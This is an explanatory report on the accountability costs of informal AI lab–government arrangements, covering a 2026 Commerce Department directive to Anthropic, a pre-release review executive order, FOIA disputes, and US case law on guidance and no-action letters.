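# Informal agreements between AI labs and governments and their accountability costs

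## Informal agreements and the formal rules they replace

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all of its customers that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the government's security concern.

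Governments deal with the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, largely through private or voluntary arrangements. An informal agreement is an undertaking between a company and a government that is not backed by a statute, published rule or enforceable contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a US federal approach that has relied mostly on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and powers that agencies already had. Bills to require testing before release were still proposals in July 2026. Long before AI, agencies in other fields used letters and understandings as a quicker alternative to making rules. The costs and gains of informal agreements are therefore easiest to see by comparing them with the formal rulemaking procedure.

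### Pledges, memoranda, letters and briefings

One form of informal agreement is the public pledge, a set of promises that companies make, often at a government event, as leading AI developers did at the White House in 2023. Anyone can read a pledge, but it normally creates no legal duty to the government that hosted the event.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, usually without legal force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to receive major new models before and after their release. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements made no provision for telling the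 public about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

In a comfort letter, officials tell one party that it may go ahead, or that they do not intend to act against it. The best-known kind is the no-action letter, in which agency staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the party does what it has described. The Commerce Department went further on June 26, 2026, when it wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a license to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from that letter.

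A private directive is an order that one company receives and the public cannot read. The June 12 letter to Anthropic was one. Export lawyers call this kind of letter an is-informed letter because in it the Commerce Department "informs" a company that it needs a license. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it could give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China, often as a first step towards public restrictions, but had never sent one this broad.

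Unlike an agreement, a directive carries the risk of a penalty for a company that ignores it. It belongs with the others because officials use it in place of a published rule and because it may influence what companies later agree to "voluntarily". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over government records, reports that OpenAI agreed in the same month to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. The government had requested this without issuing a public order. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind.

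Briefings leave the least documentation. Officials and companies meet, one side describes its plans or an incident, and there may be no document for anyone to request afterwards. On August 4, 2026, several technology companies traveled to Washington to go over the federal framework for reviewing AI models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to make the framework public.

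### How an agency makes a binding rule

A legislative rule is an agency rule with the force of law. Because it binds everyone, including courts, as a statute does, Congress sets conditions for making one. The default conditions are in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), whose text is in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains how agencies follow them in practice.

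An agency needs authority from Congress to make a rule, and it must cite that authority when it proposes the rule. Opponents can then read the statute and argue that Congress did not grant that much power. Outsiders could not do this with confidence for the Anthropic letter in June 2026. Just Security inferred from press reports that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 was "most likely" the letter's legal basis.

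Next the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. This lets people learn of the proposal even if the agency would never have thought to invite them to a meeting. In March 2026, for example, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), its proposal for handling requests for its own records.

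The agency then typically allows at least 30 days for any interested person to send in data or arguments. Customers, rivals and university laboratories have the same right to comment as the company the rule would regulate. The agency must consider the comments and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, which in practice includes answers to the comments. The public can hold the agency to these reasons because a court will later judge the rule by them. The White House budget office also reviews drafts of significant rules, and the most expensive rules need a cost-benefit analysis.

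The agency publishes the final rule, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect, so that people have time to prepare or go to court. Someone with a grievance may then ask a court to review the "final agency action", a completed decision with legal consequences. The court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory powers, violated the Constitution or skipped a required step. Congress can also overturn the rule under a fast-track procedure.

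Congress allowed several exceptions to these requirements. Section 553 doesn't cover military and foreign affairs functions, grants or contracts. Agencies may issue guidance documents without public comment because these only explain how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Courts have tests for identifying guidance that functions as a rule. An agency may also skip public comment for "good cause", for instance when delay would harm the public.

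These exceptions narrow the difference between formal rules and secret letters. A concern about a model's hacking ability might well have qualified as an emergency or a matter of foreign affairs, so the public might have had no chance to comment on a formal rule either. But an agency that claims good cause must include that finding, with a brief statement of its reasons, in the rule it issues. Even the emergency route within section 553 therefore normally produces a public text, which the is-informed letter did not.

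### Four measures

Four measures make it possible to compare such different arrangements with one another and with a rule.

Speed is the time from the start of talks, or from the event that prompted them, until the terms take effect. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the June 12 letter. For a rule, the usual comment period and the delay before it takes effect add up to about 60 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or read the comments. The department lifted the controls entirely on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. A comment period that opened on June 12 would still have had more than a week left.

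An arrangement is transparent if outsiders can read its terms and learn how officials applied them. Some arrangements may be only partly transparent. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered frontier model before release. A model is covered if it passes a classified threshold of cyber capability. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the detailed framework agencies wrote under the order was still unpublished in September. Outsiders also could not learn how the government chose the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

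Contestability is the chance to object, either beforehand or in court afterwards, and it matters most for people who are not party to the deal. On June 23, 2026, a company called Legion LegalTech sued the United States over the Anthropic letter. It had no opportunity to object before the models became unavailable, and the controls were gone a week after it filed. Third-party suits also matter because the company that receives a letter may prefer to negotiate, as it will need the same officials again.

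The last measure, enforceability, is whether anyone can compel performance or penalize a breach. It applies to the government's promises as much as to the company's. The Commerce Department's June 26 letter recorded a commitment by Anthropic to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards" and on releases of the models but, as Axios noted, did not elaborate. It would be hard for either side to prove a breach of that commitment. A private directive can be quick and enforceable but closed to outsiders, so an arrangement that does well on one measure may do poorly on another.

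### Asking for the records

Where the government does not publish a text, the main legal route to it is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Any person may ask a federal agency for records. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, or longer in unusual circumstances, and a requester who hears nothing in time may sue. Under the U.S. Code, the judge decides the matter afresh and may read the documents in private, and the agency must justify each refusal. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the parts it withholds. In practice, responses take longer than the statute allows. ONCD's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 lists a backlog of 239 requests against 65 processed.

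Nine exemptions limit the right, and two matter most for AI. Exemption 1 covers national security material that officials have properly classified. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In a 2019 case about food-stamp data, the Supreme Court broadened the meaning of "confidential", so it is now enough that the owner treats the information as private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Department guidance, as summarized on Mondaq, goes further and tells agencies to treat closely held information as confidential unless something at the time suggested that the government would publish it. The department also explains that even the older case law categorically protected information that a company gave voluntarily and did not customarily release. Exemption 4 therefore tends to cover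 the records that voluntary programs produce, but it is a much poorer fit for rules that the government wrote itself.

Protect Democracy's request for the federal framework shows both points. The group filed on August 7, 2026, and sued on September 1, after no agency had agreed to expedite the request. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on October 30 ONCD withheld every record it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the accompanying index, which describes each of the 30 records (60 pages in total) and gives the ground for withholding it. For 28 messages to AI labs that identified trusted partners, ONCD cited Exemption 4 and two others. For the seven-page framework, it cited national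 security, a cybersecurity statute and Exemption 5 (which protects internal deliberations and privileged advice), but not Exemption 4.

Protect Democracy argued in September that the framework appeared to be unclassified, since officials had reportedly shared it with private companies. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds. So far the request has yielded the framework's title, date and length.

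### Why a President's own acts are harder to review

FOIA expressly covers the Executive Office of the President, which made a request to ONCD possible. But in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a dispute over how the census divides seats in the House of Representatives, the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA because Congress had not clearly said it meant to include the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing military bases, the Court used the same reasoning to hold that when officials only recommend and the President decides, their recommendations are not final agency action, so courts cannot review them under the APA.

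A President can issue an order without a proposal, comments or a statement of reasons, even when the power comes entirely from a statute and Congress could have given it to an agency instead. The law professor Kathryn Kovacs criticizes this result in *Constraining the Statutory President* and argues that *Franklin* was wrong. The opposing concern is the separation of powers. Open Casebook's *Franklin v. Massachusetts* calls the idea of a President waiting for public comments "pretty far-fetched" and notes that the Court avoided deciding whether Congress could impose such a duty. The disagreement is over whether a general word like "agency" includes the President when Congress did not say so.

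People can challenge the President's orders in court by bringing constitutional claims or by suing an agency that carries an order out. *Ninth Circuit Holds Agency Action Directed by Executive Order Arbitrary and Capricious* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, discusses *Nebraska v. Su*, in which a federal appeals court found an agency's action under an executive order unlawful. A challenger therefore looks for an agency decision with legal consequences. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 could plausibly be one, subject to the special limits of export law. Executive Order 14409 is harder to challenge because the Congressional Research Service reads it as stopping short of licensing or compulsory clearance. If a developer can decline to take part without penalty, a court may find no legal consequence to review.

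## Guidance documents and the limits of voluntary programs

For decades courts have had to decide whether people can really decline something that an agency calls optional. Most of the disputes have been about guidance, such as memos, bulletins, manuals and FAQs. In theory guidance binds no one, and a company can propose another approach, which the agency should consider fairly.

Agencies issue guidance because statutes and regulations leave much to officials' judgment, and companies want to know in advance how officials will use it. Officials can also write and revise guidance much faster than regulations. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) cites estimates that an agency has 20, 40 or 200 times as many pages of guidance as of regulations.

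Critics argue that agencies apply guidance rigidly and that companies are afraid to depart from it. If so, an agency can call its rules guidance and regulate as it likes without consulting anyone. Legal scholars had mostly studied this complaint through court cases, which involve only a tiny share of guidance. Parrillo instead interviewed people who write guidance, follow it or challenge it.

### Why companies follow guidance

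Parrillo interviewed 135 people about eight fields of regulation between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. Industry accounted for 48% of them and career agency officials for 26%, and most of the others came from nonprofits and unions. Of the 100 people outside government, 58 had once worked for an agency. Parrillo started with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure and supported the research, then asked interviewees for more names. This is a good way to find well-informed people, but it doesn't produce a random sample. The study can therefore explain how the pressure to follow guidance works, but not what share of companies give in to it.

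Companies feel the most pressure when they need an agency's permission to do business. A drug maker cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the studies it must run first can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A former senior official told Parrillo that the way to get approval is to "find out what FDA wants", then "do it and don't argue". The incentive to comply grows with the value of the permission, the uncertainty about getting it and the cost of applying again after a refusal. It also grows with the agency's freedom to delay, because a rival may reach the market first.

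Some companies escape this pressure once they have their permit, or because they can keep an old one. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Parrillo that pesticide makers do whatever the agency asks before it registers a product, but feel free to refuse afterwards, when the agency can cancel the registration only through a long proceeding. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its permit can run on the old one until the agency decides, so it is freer to argue. Car makers, by contrast, cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, so even a year's delay can hurt them.

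Repeated dealings have a similar effect. Several agencies may examine the same bank, and a typical bank is examined for several weeks about once a year. The rules are so complicated that examiners will always find some mistake, and a bank wants them to treat it as an honest one. A former senior Federal Reserve official, who has also advised banks, said, "If you lose the trust of the agency, nothing else matters." A bank could easily lose that trust by replying that a document was "only guidance." Another interviewee estimated that a bank would not antagonize its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million. Many projects to improve poor people's access to banking fall in the smaller range, so cautious guidance can block them even though nobody has forbidden them.

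Fear of enforcement is the most obvious reason to comply, but Parrillo found that its strength varies with how likely the agency is to notice a violation, what an investigation costs even if the company wins, and how large the penalty is. In some fields, seeking a neutral hearing is so risky that companies settle, much as a criminal defendant may accept a plea bargain. Compliance officers, whose numbers have grown rapidly since the early 1990s, also have career reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator.

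The pressure was much weaker at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. OSHA approves nothing in advance. It has so few inspectors that the average employer would wait 70 to 140 years for an inspection, interviewees estimated, and officials at the nonprofit Public Citizen said fines were often $3,000 to $5,000. A safety consultant who had spent 29 years at OSHA said the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all". Large companies paid more attention, though some thought they knew more about safety than OSHA did.

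These differences support Parrillo's explanation, since companies complied least where the sources of pressure were missing. They also help explain why, two decades earlier, OSHA tried to create pressure of its own.

### OSHA's Cooperative Compliance Program

OSHA (1997) set up the Cooperative Compliance Program in a directive that took effect on November 25, 1997. The agency had collected injury records from about 80,000 employers, mainly in manufacturing. For each workplace, it calculated the number of injuries and illnesses that led to lost or restricted work days per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly the yearly hours of 100 full-time employees. Workplaces with a rate of 7.0 or more went on a "primary inspection list", and OSHA planned to inspect all of them comprehensively by the end of 1999.

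Most employers on the list could get off it by signing an agreement. They promised to find and correct hazards, involve their workers, send OSHA their injury records each year and run a comprehensive safety program. OSHA modeled that program on guidelines it had issued in 1989 and described as voluntary. In return, the chance of an inspection over two years fell from certainty to at most 3 in 10. A workplace with no more than 100 workers, in a firm with no more than 500, could reduce it to 1 in 10 by also asking state safety consultants for help. OSHA excluded the workplaces with the worst records, including any with a rate of 28 or higher.

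The process was quick because OSHA's offices had until December 5 to send the letters and employers had until January 30, 1998, to reply. Outsiders could read the terms, and employers had to post OSHA's letter where their workers would see it. An employer could leave at any time but then went back on the primary list. OSHA could also put an employer back on that list for breaking its promises, so the penalty for breach was the same as for refusing to join.

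According to Relias Media's *DOL defends partnership program in court*, OSHA invited 12,000 employers and more than 10,000, or 87%, accepted. Employers that refused were certain to be inspected, so even those that disliked the program had a reason to sign. The acceptance rate may therefore overstate the enthusiasm the article describes, although the program did have attractions, such as lower workers' compensation costs.

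In February 1998 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. The court suspended the program while it considered the case. On April 9, 1999, it ruled for the challengers in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor*.

OSHA's main defense was that the directive required nothing, since an employer that stayed out broke no law and paid no fine. The judges looked at the practical effect and called the program's voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures". An inspection could go on for weeks and disrupt work, and OSHA did not deny that it could be as burdensome as a fine. One of the directive's listed aims was to "leverage" OSHA's limited resources, which the court took to mean that the agency was deliberately using its power to inspect to make employers adopt safety programs.

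OSHA also argued that the directive was a procedural rule and so needed no public comment. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because employers had to do more than the law required in order to join. They had to address hazards that no OSHA standard covered and generally follow voluntary standards, industry practices and even suppliers' safety recommendations. The judges thought OSHA would have had a creditable argument if the program had merely let employers replace an OSHA inspection with an equivalent one of their own. The decision therefore depended on the combination of a threat and new demands.

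OSHA's last argument was that it had only issued a general statement of policy, which is a form of guidance. Under an earlier case, a policy statement must apply only to the future and leave officials free to decide individual cases. The directive did neither, because OSHA had already decided to inspect everyone who stayed out and admitted that its inspectors had no discretion about this.

The court struck down the directive and left OSHA free to issue it again after notice and comment. Judge Laurence Silberman dissented only because he thought the challengers should have gone to a lower court first. The majority did not decide whether the inspections would also have violated the Constitution's limits on searches.

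Who gained from the ruling is less clear. Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court* reported Labor Secretary Alexis Herman's statement that the ruling did not affect OSHA's policy of targeting the most dangerous workplaces. More than 10,000 employers therefore lost a way to lower their chance of inspection, while OSHA kept its power to inspect them. The reduction may have been smaller than it looked, though. The court noted that OSHA did not claim it would have inspected all 12,500 or so workplaces without the directive. An employer that joined and faced a 30% chance of inspection could have been worse off than before the program existed.

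The OSHA ruling was relevant to other agencies that had tried to replace inspections with cooperative programs. Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999) listed the EPA, the FDA and the Fish and Wildlife Service among them.

### When courts will review guidance

The Chamber could go straight to the appeals court because the workplace-safety statute allows this for OSHA standards. Most challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act and must show that the agency action is final. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The first condition rules out drafts and interim steps.

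In *Bennett*, ranchers and irrigation districts challenged an opinion that the Fish and Wildlife Service had written for another agency about protecting endangered fish. The other agency could in principle have ignored the opinion, but following its conditions protected that agency from liability under the Endangered Species Act. The Court allowed the challenge because this protection gave the opinion legal consequences. A document can be final even if it formally leaves its recipient free to choose.

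The second condition makes guidance harder to challenge. Hylas (2017) points out in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act* that it overlaps with the tests that separate legislative rules from guidance. If a document is genuine guidance, a court may refuse to review it until the agency enforces it against someone. A company would then have to defy its regulator and risk a penalty to find out whether the regulator was right. Most of the companies Parrillo describes would rather comply.

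The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) offers a way around this problem. Under a 1992 rule, state permits for power plants and factories had to include regular emissions monitoring if the underlying pollution standard required none. In 1998 the EPA posted on its website a 19-page guidance document, signed by two of its officials, that told states to check whether the monitoring in existing standards was adequate and to add more where it was not. Power companies and industry groups sued, saying that a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars and that state officials were already using the guidance to insist on stricter monitoring.

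The EPA replied that the document was not binding, and pointed to a closing paragraph that described it as only guidance and not final agency action. The judges dismissed that paragraph as boilerplate that the agency had put in all its guidance since 1991. They held that a document is binding "for all practical purposes" if the agency treats it like a legislative rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or states to believe that it will reject permits that don't comply. The EPA had conceded that its position on the main legal question was settled, and nearly every state had complied.

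The court found the guidance final, so companies could challenge the policy itself without waiting for a dispute over one plant's permit. The 1992 rule filled gaps in monitoring requirements, but the guidance had states rewrite standards that already required some monitoring. The court held that the EPA had in effect amended its own rule, which it could not do without the rulemaking procedure.

The D.C. Circuit (2017) dismissed a case in which petitioners argued that a change in the EPA's approach to particle pollution made it too easy for projects to pass legal limits. For larger particles, the court found that the new provisions bound neither the agency nor anyone else, so there was no final action to review. For finer particles, the petitioners could not show that the change was likely to hurt them. People who think an agency has been too lenient often face this difficulty, because the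 company that benefits has no reason to complain and outsiders must prove their own injury.

Judges find it hard to distinguish rules from guidance. The D.C. Circuit (2019) admitted that "predictable answers have eluded courts and commentators" on the question. An agency trying to stay within the limits of guidance therefore cannot be sure what those limits are.

### Would strict review make agencies say less?

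That uncertainty may lead officials to decide that it is easier to publish nothing, because an agency that loses in court has to start again with notice and comment. Parrillo thinks a strict enough test could have this effect across much of the government. Senior officials generally know that companies that need approvals will follow whatever guidance they write. If that knowledge counted as an unlawful intent to bind, many agencies, perhaps most, could never issue guidance.

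If agencies stopped issuing guidance, companies would still face the same officials with the same discretion, but would know less about what those officials wanted. A former senior FDA official thought that drug makers should be grateful to learn, before spending $100 million on a trial design, that the agency would reject it. Small companies would probably suffer most, since they are less likely to know someone at the agency they can ask.

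The judges in *Appalachian Power* were more worried about how easily agencies can issue guidance. They wrote that a broad statute leads to a vague regulation, and that a few words of regulation can lead to hundreds of pages of guidance on which the public never had a say. On this view, an agency that issues less guidance may put more into proper rules. The D.C. Circuit had an example in the EPA's 1992 promise to use rulemaking if it found federal monitoring standards inadequate.

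Parrillo's interviews suggest that agencies also respond by choosing their words more carefully. Officials at several agencies said they avoid mandatory language such as "shall", and a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA thought a standard disclaimer would usually satisfy a court. Despite *Appalachian Power*, judges mostly look at a document's wording and seldom investigate how officials use it. Parrillo found only one appeals court ruling that clearly relied on an agency's rigid practice alone, and the judges in that case disagreed about what the practice was. A strict test of wording could therefore change the language of the documents without reducing the pressure on companies.

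An agency can also choose to invite public comments on guidance, as the FDA does by publishing some of its guidance in draft. This gives outsiders a say without the full rulemaking procedure, but a trade association official said that companies seeking product approval almost always follow even the drafts.

### Reforms since 2017

Parrillo's research also led to a recommendation from ACUS. *Agency Guidance Through Policy Statements* (2017) summarizes the recommendation, which lists steps agencies can take to stay flexible and, where appropriate, to involve the public in writing or changing a policy statement. It covers only policy statements, in which an agency says how it plans to use its discretion. It leaves out interpretive rules, which explain what the law means, because courts have not settled whether an agency may treat those as binding. ACUS has no power to make agencies follow its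 recommendations.

Agencies find it hard to apply guidance flexibly. In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony argued that agencies often intended to bind people through guidance while pretending otherwise. Parrillo thinks officials are usually inflexible for more ordinary reasons. If one company gets an exception, its competitors complain of favoritism or ask for the same treatment, and reporters and members of Congress may ask questions. Parrillo would prefer that agencies explain each exception in writing and then allow it to everyone in the same position, but staff need time to judge each request, and senior officials often have to approve it.

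In 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13891 required agencies to issue regulations on how they would produce guidance, and to put their guidance in searchable public databases. According to *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024), from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, 32 departments and agencies issued such regulations. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2021 and told agencies to rescind the regulations. The institute regards this as a loss for people who need to know all the rules that apply to them. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but this did not by itself restore the regulations that agencies had withdrawn.

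The test for final agency action has been more stable. The Supreme Court applied it again in 2016 in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.*, holding that landowners could challenge the Army Corps' formal finding that their property contained federally protected waters. Federal district courts in Missouri, Maryland and Indiana were still citing that decision in 2026, according to its entry in the citation index Syfert. Anyone challenging guidance today therefore has to meet the same two conditions as in 1997.

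### Telling a voluntary program from a rule

Courts have no single formula for deciding whether a program that an agency calls voluntary is in fact a rule. The OSHA and EPA cases suggest asking what the agency threatens to do to those who decline and whether there is a real chance to depart from the terms.

To judge whether a program is voluntary, it helps to compare a company that declines with the same company if the program had never existed. If the company only misses out on a benefit, such as free advice, it has lost nothing it had before. OSHA, by contrast, promised to inspect every workplace that stayed out of its program, including some it would otherwise have left alone. The threat matters more if the program also asks for things the law does not require. High participation is weak evidence that a program is voluntary, because a generous offer and a frightening threat would both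 produce it.

The second question depends on how and when officials respond to requests for exceptions. A disclaimer is weak evidence that guidance is voluntary if officials never grant exceptions. A former FDA official told Parrillo that when a drug maker proposes to depart from guidance, the agency often replies that it may, "but it will be a review issue". The company then learns whether its approach is acceptable only after it has paid for the studies. It is formally free to depart from the guidance, but few companies would take that risk.

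Both questions are easiest to answer when the agency has put its terms in writing, as OSHA did. They are much harder when nobody has threatened a company but it complies because it will need the same officials' approval next year. Judges once asked whether a policy had a "substantial impact" on the public, which might have covered such cases, but decades ago they abandoned that as the general test for when an agency must make a rule. An AI developer that joined the review program under Executive Order 14409 for fear of receiving a letter like Anthropic's would have the same problem, because it would need evidence that officials had linked participation to such a letter.

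## No-action letters and OpenAI's restructuring

Companies often ask for informal treatment. A business that is unsure whether its plan is legal wants an answer before it spends money, and a formal ruling may take years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets and public companies, has answered such questions for decades through no-action letters. OpenAI obtained a comparable assurance in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose its restructuring.

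### How a no-action request works

The requester begins by describing what it plans to do. Lockhart's *SEC No-Action Letters* describes a typical case, in which a stockholder wants to sell shares without first registering them with the SEC. The staff generally rely on the requester's account instead of investigating. In a 1989 letter about an options trading system, an SEC division director wrote that the staff's position rested only on what the requester had told them and might change if the facts did. A requester that leaves out an awkward fact therefore gets very little protection.

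Disputes over shareholder proposals show how the rest of the procedure works. Before its annual meeting, a public company sends shareholders proxy materials, which describe the matters they will vote on. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include proposals from eligible shareholders unless one of thirteen grounds for exclusion applies, such as that the proposal concerns the company's ordinary business. A company that wants to leave a proposal out must notify the SEC and the shareholder, and until recently it would usually ask for a no-action letter at the same time.

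In February 2023 the supermarket chain Kroger asked Securities and Exchange Commission staff for a no-action letter so that it could exclude a shareholder proposal. The dispute led to the Fifth Circuit's *National Center for Public Policy Research v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2024). The National Center, a conservative group that owned Kroger shares, had proposed a report on the risks of leaving "viewpoint" and "ideology" out of the company's equal opportunity policy. It wrote to the staff to oppose Kroger's request, noting that they had refused to let companies exclude nearly identical proposals with a different political slant, including one from 2019 on sexual orientation and gender identity. On April 12 the staff replied that there was "some basis" for Kroger's view that it could exclude the proposal because it related to ordinary business. They did not explain why they had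 treated the two proposals differently.

The SEC publishes its staff's letters, so lawyers can search them for cases like their own. People have long disagreed about how much the staff should explain. In 1970 ACUS recommended that the advice come with a public statement of the facts and reasons. One critic replied that staff would write cautiously if they expected others to treat their words as precedent, and that people would lose the quick help the letters were meant to give. The Kroger exchange, which took about two months, supports both sides. A long explanation would have slowed it, but without one the National Center could not tell whether the staff had treated it fairly.

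Other companies do use published letters. In 2026 AT&T left out a proposal on workforce diversity data and justified this with a short notice citing one letter that the staff had sent to a different company in 2021 (Solorzano, Rutenberg and Thomas, 2026, *From No‑Action to Court Action*). In the Kroger case, the majority called such letters persuasive at most, since the staff advise on one situation at a time, but Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought they serve as precedent for later decisions.

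### What the letter does not settle

In a no-action letter, the staff promise only what they will recommend. The commissioners may ignore that recommendation and bring a case. A court may read the law differently, and private plaintiffs can still sue. A shareholder whose proposal a company has excluded can sue over the exclusion even if the staff sided with the company.

Shareholders hardly ever sued companies for excluding their proposals. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the 50 years before the staff changed their practice in November 2025. A lawsuit probably seemed not worth bringing once the staff had agreed with the company, and shareholders had little time to file one. Kroger, for example, sent out its proxy materials thirty days after it received its letter. The letters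 thus had far more practical than legal effect, and some of the people whose proposals were excluded tried to sue the SEC instead.

### Why courts mostly refuse to review the letters

In 1971, Bruce Kixmiller, a shareholder in the Washington Post Company, submitted three proposals, including one for the board to cap employees' pay at $75,000. The company argued that holders of his class of stock could not vote on such matters, and the SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend action if the company left the proposals out. Kixmiller asked the commissioners to review the question themselves, and they declined.

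In *Kixmiller v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1974), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the securities statute allowed it to review only "orders" of the Commission, and the staff cannot issue orders. The court had earlier reviewed a no-action position that the commissioners had examined and approved, though the Supreme Court later set that decision aside because the dispute had ended. The commissioners could therefore keep a staff letter out of the appeals court by declining to review it. The court accepted this partly because of the workload, since the staff had processed 7,023 proxy statements in fiscal 1973. It also noted that Kixmiller could still sue the company.

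In a second case, two Chicago futures exchanges objected when the SEC staff agreed not to recommend action against a rival system for trading options on government debt. The exchanges said the system was itself an exchange and had to register as one. In *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Easterbrook (1989) doubted that they could demand the prosecution of someone else, and that a position the staff could change the next day was final. But he decided the case on the ground that an agency has discretion over whom to prosecute. A judge reviewing a rejected complaint doesn't see the other work the staff would have to drop to pursue it. He left room for review where an agency had an improper motive, such as punishing people for their political donations.

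The exchanges had more success challenging a formal SEC decision. At the meeting where the commissioners chose not to object to the letter, they also registered the company that guaranteed the system's trades. Easterbrook treated this registration as a final order, which anyone it had legally injured could challenge. The form of the SEC's decision thus determined whether the exchanges could challenge it in court.

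### PredictIt and the loss of a letter

Kixmiller and the exchanges wanted the government to act against somebody else, whereas a company that built its business in reliance on a no-action letter would be complaining about losing it.

PredictIt, a website where people trade on the outcomes of political events, opened in 2014 under a no-action letter from staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Such a market normally has to register. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, had proposed a small nonprofit market for research, where traders could invest up to $850 and each contract was limited to 5,000 traders. The staff agreed not to recommend enforcement if the market kept to those terms, but they kept the right to change or end the arrangement at their discretion.

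In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, writing that the university had broken its terms but not saying which ones. They gave the market until February 15, 2023, to close all its contracts. The university did not sue, but traders, academics and companies that ran the market did, and they won a preliminary ruling from the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), Judge Duncan wrote for a divided panel. He reasoned that the letter was a license, because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) defines a license to include any "form of permission" and the university had asked for the letter to get permission. Withdrawing a license is an agency action. He concluded that the withdrawal was also final under *Bennett v. Spear*, because nobody within the CFTC could hear an appeal and because withdrawal had legal consequences.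 For the second point, he relied on the CFTC's rule that a recipient "may rely" on a no-action letter, which he argued means the agency has given up some of its freedom to act. He distinguished *Board of Trade* because nobody in *Clarke* was trying to force a prosecution.

The majority then found that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary because the staff had given no reasons. In March 2023, after the judges had heard the case, the staff sent a replacement letter that gave reasons, including that the university had let a for-profit company run the market. Duncan refused to consider the new letter because it violated an injunction the judges had already issued and because an agency may not decide first and explain later. Even if the letter counted, the staff had not given the university a chance to correct its faults, as the APA generally requires before an agency takes away a license.

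The CFTC warned that agencies would write fewer letters if each one could lead to a lawsuit. Duncan accepted that this could happen but thought agencies owed an explanation to people who had relied on them for years. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that the case could hamper regulators and hurt the firms they regulate. Judge James Ho voted with Duncan but acknowledged that no other appeals court had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as final, and that some had held the opposite. Judge James Graves dissented for that reason. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, in the Michigan Law Review, also describes the decision as a departure from earlier law.

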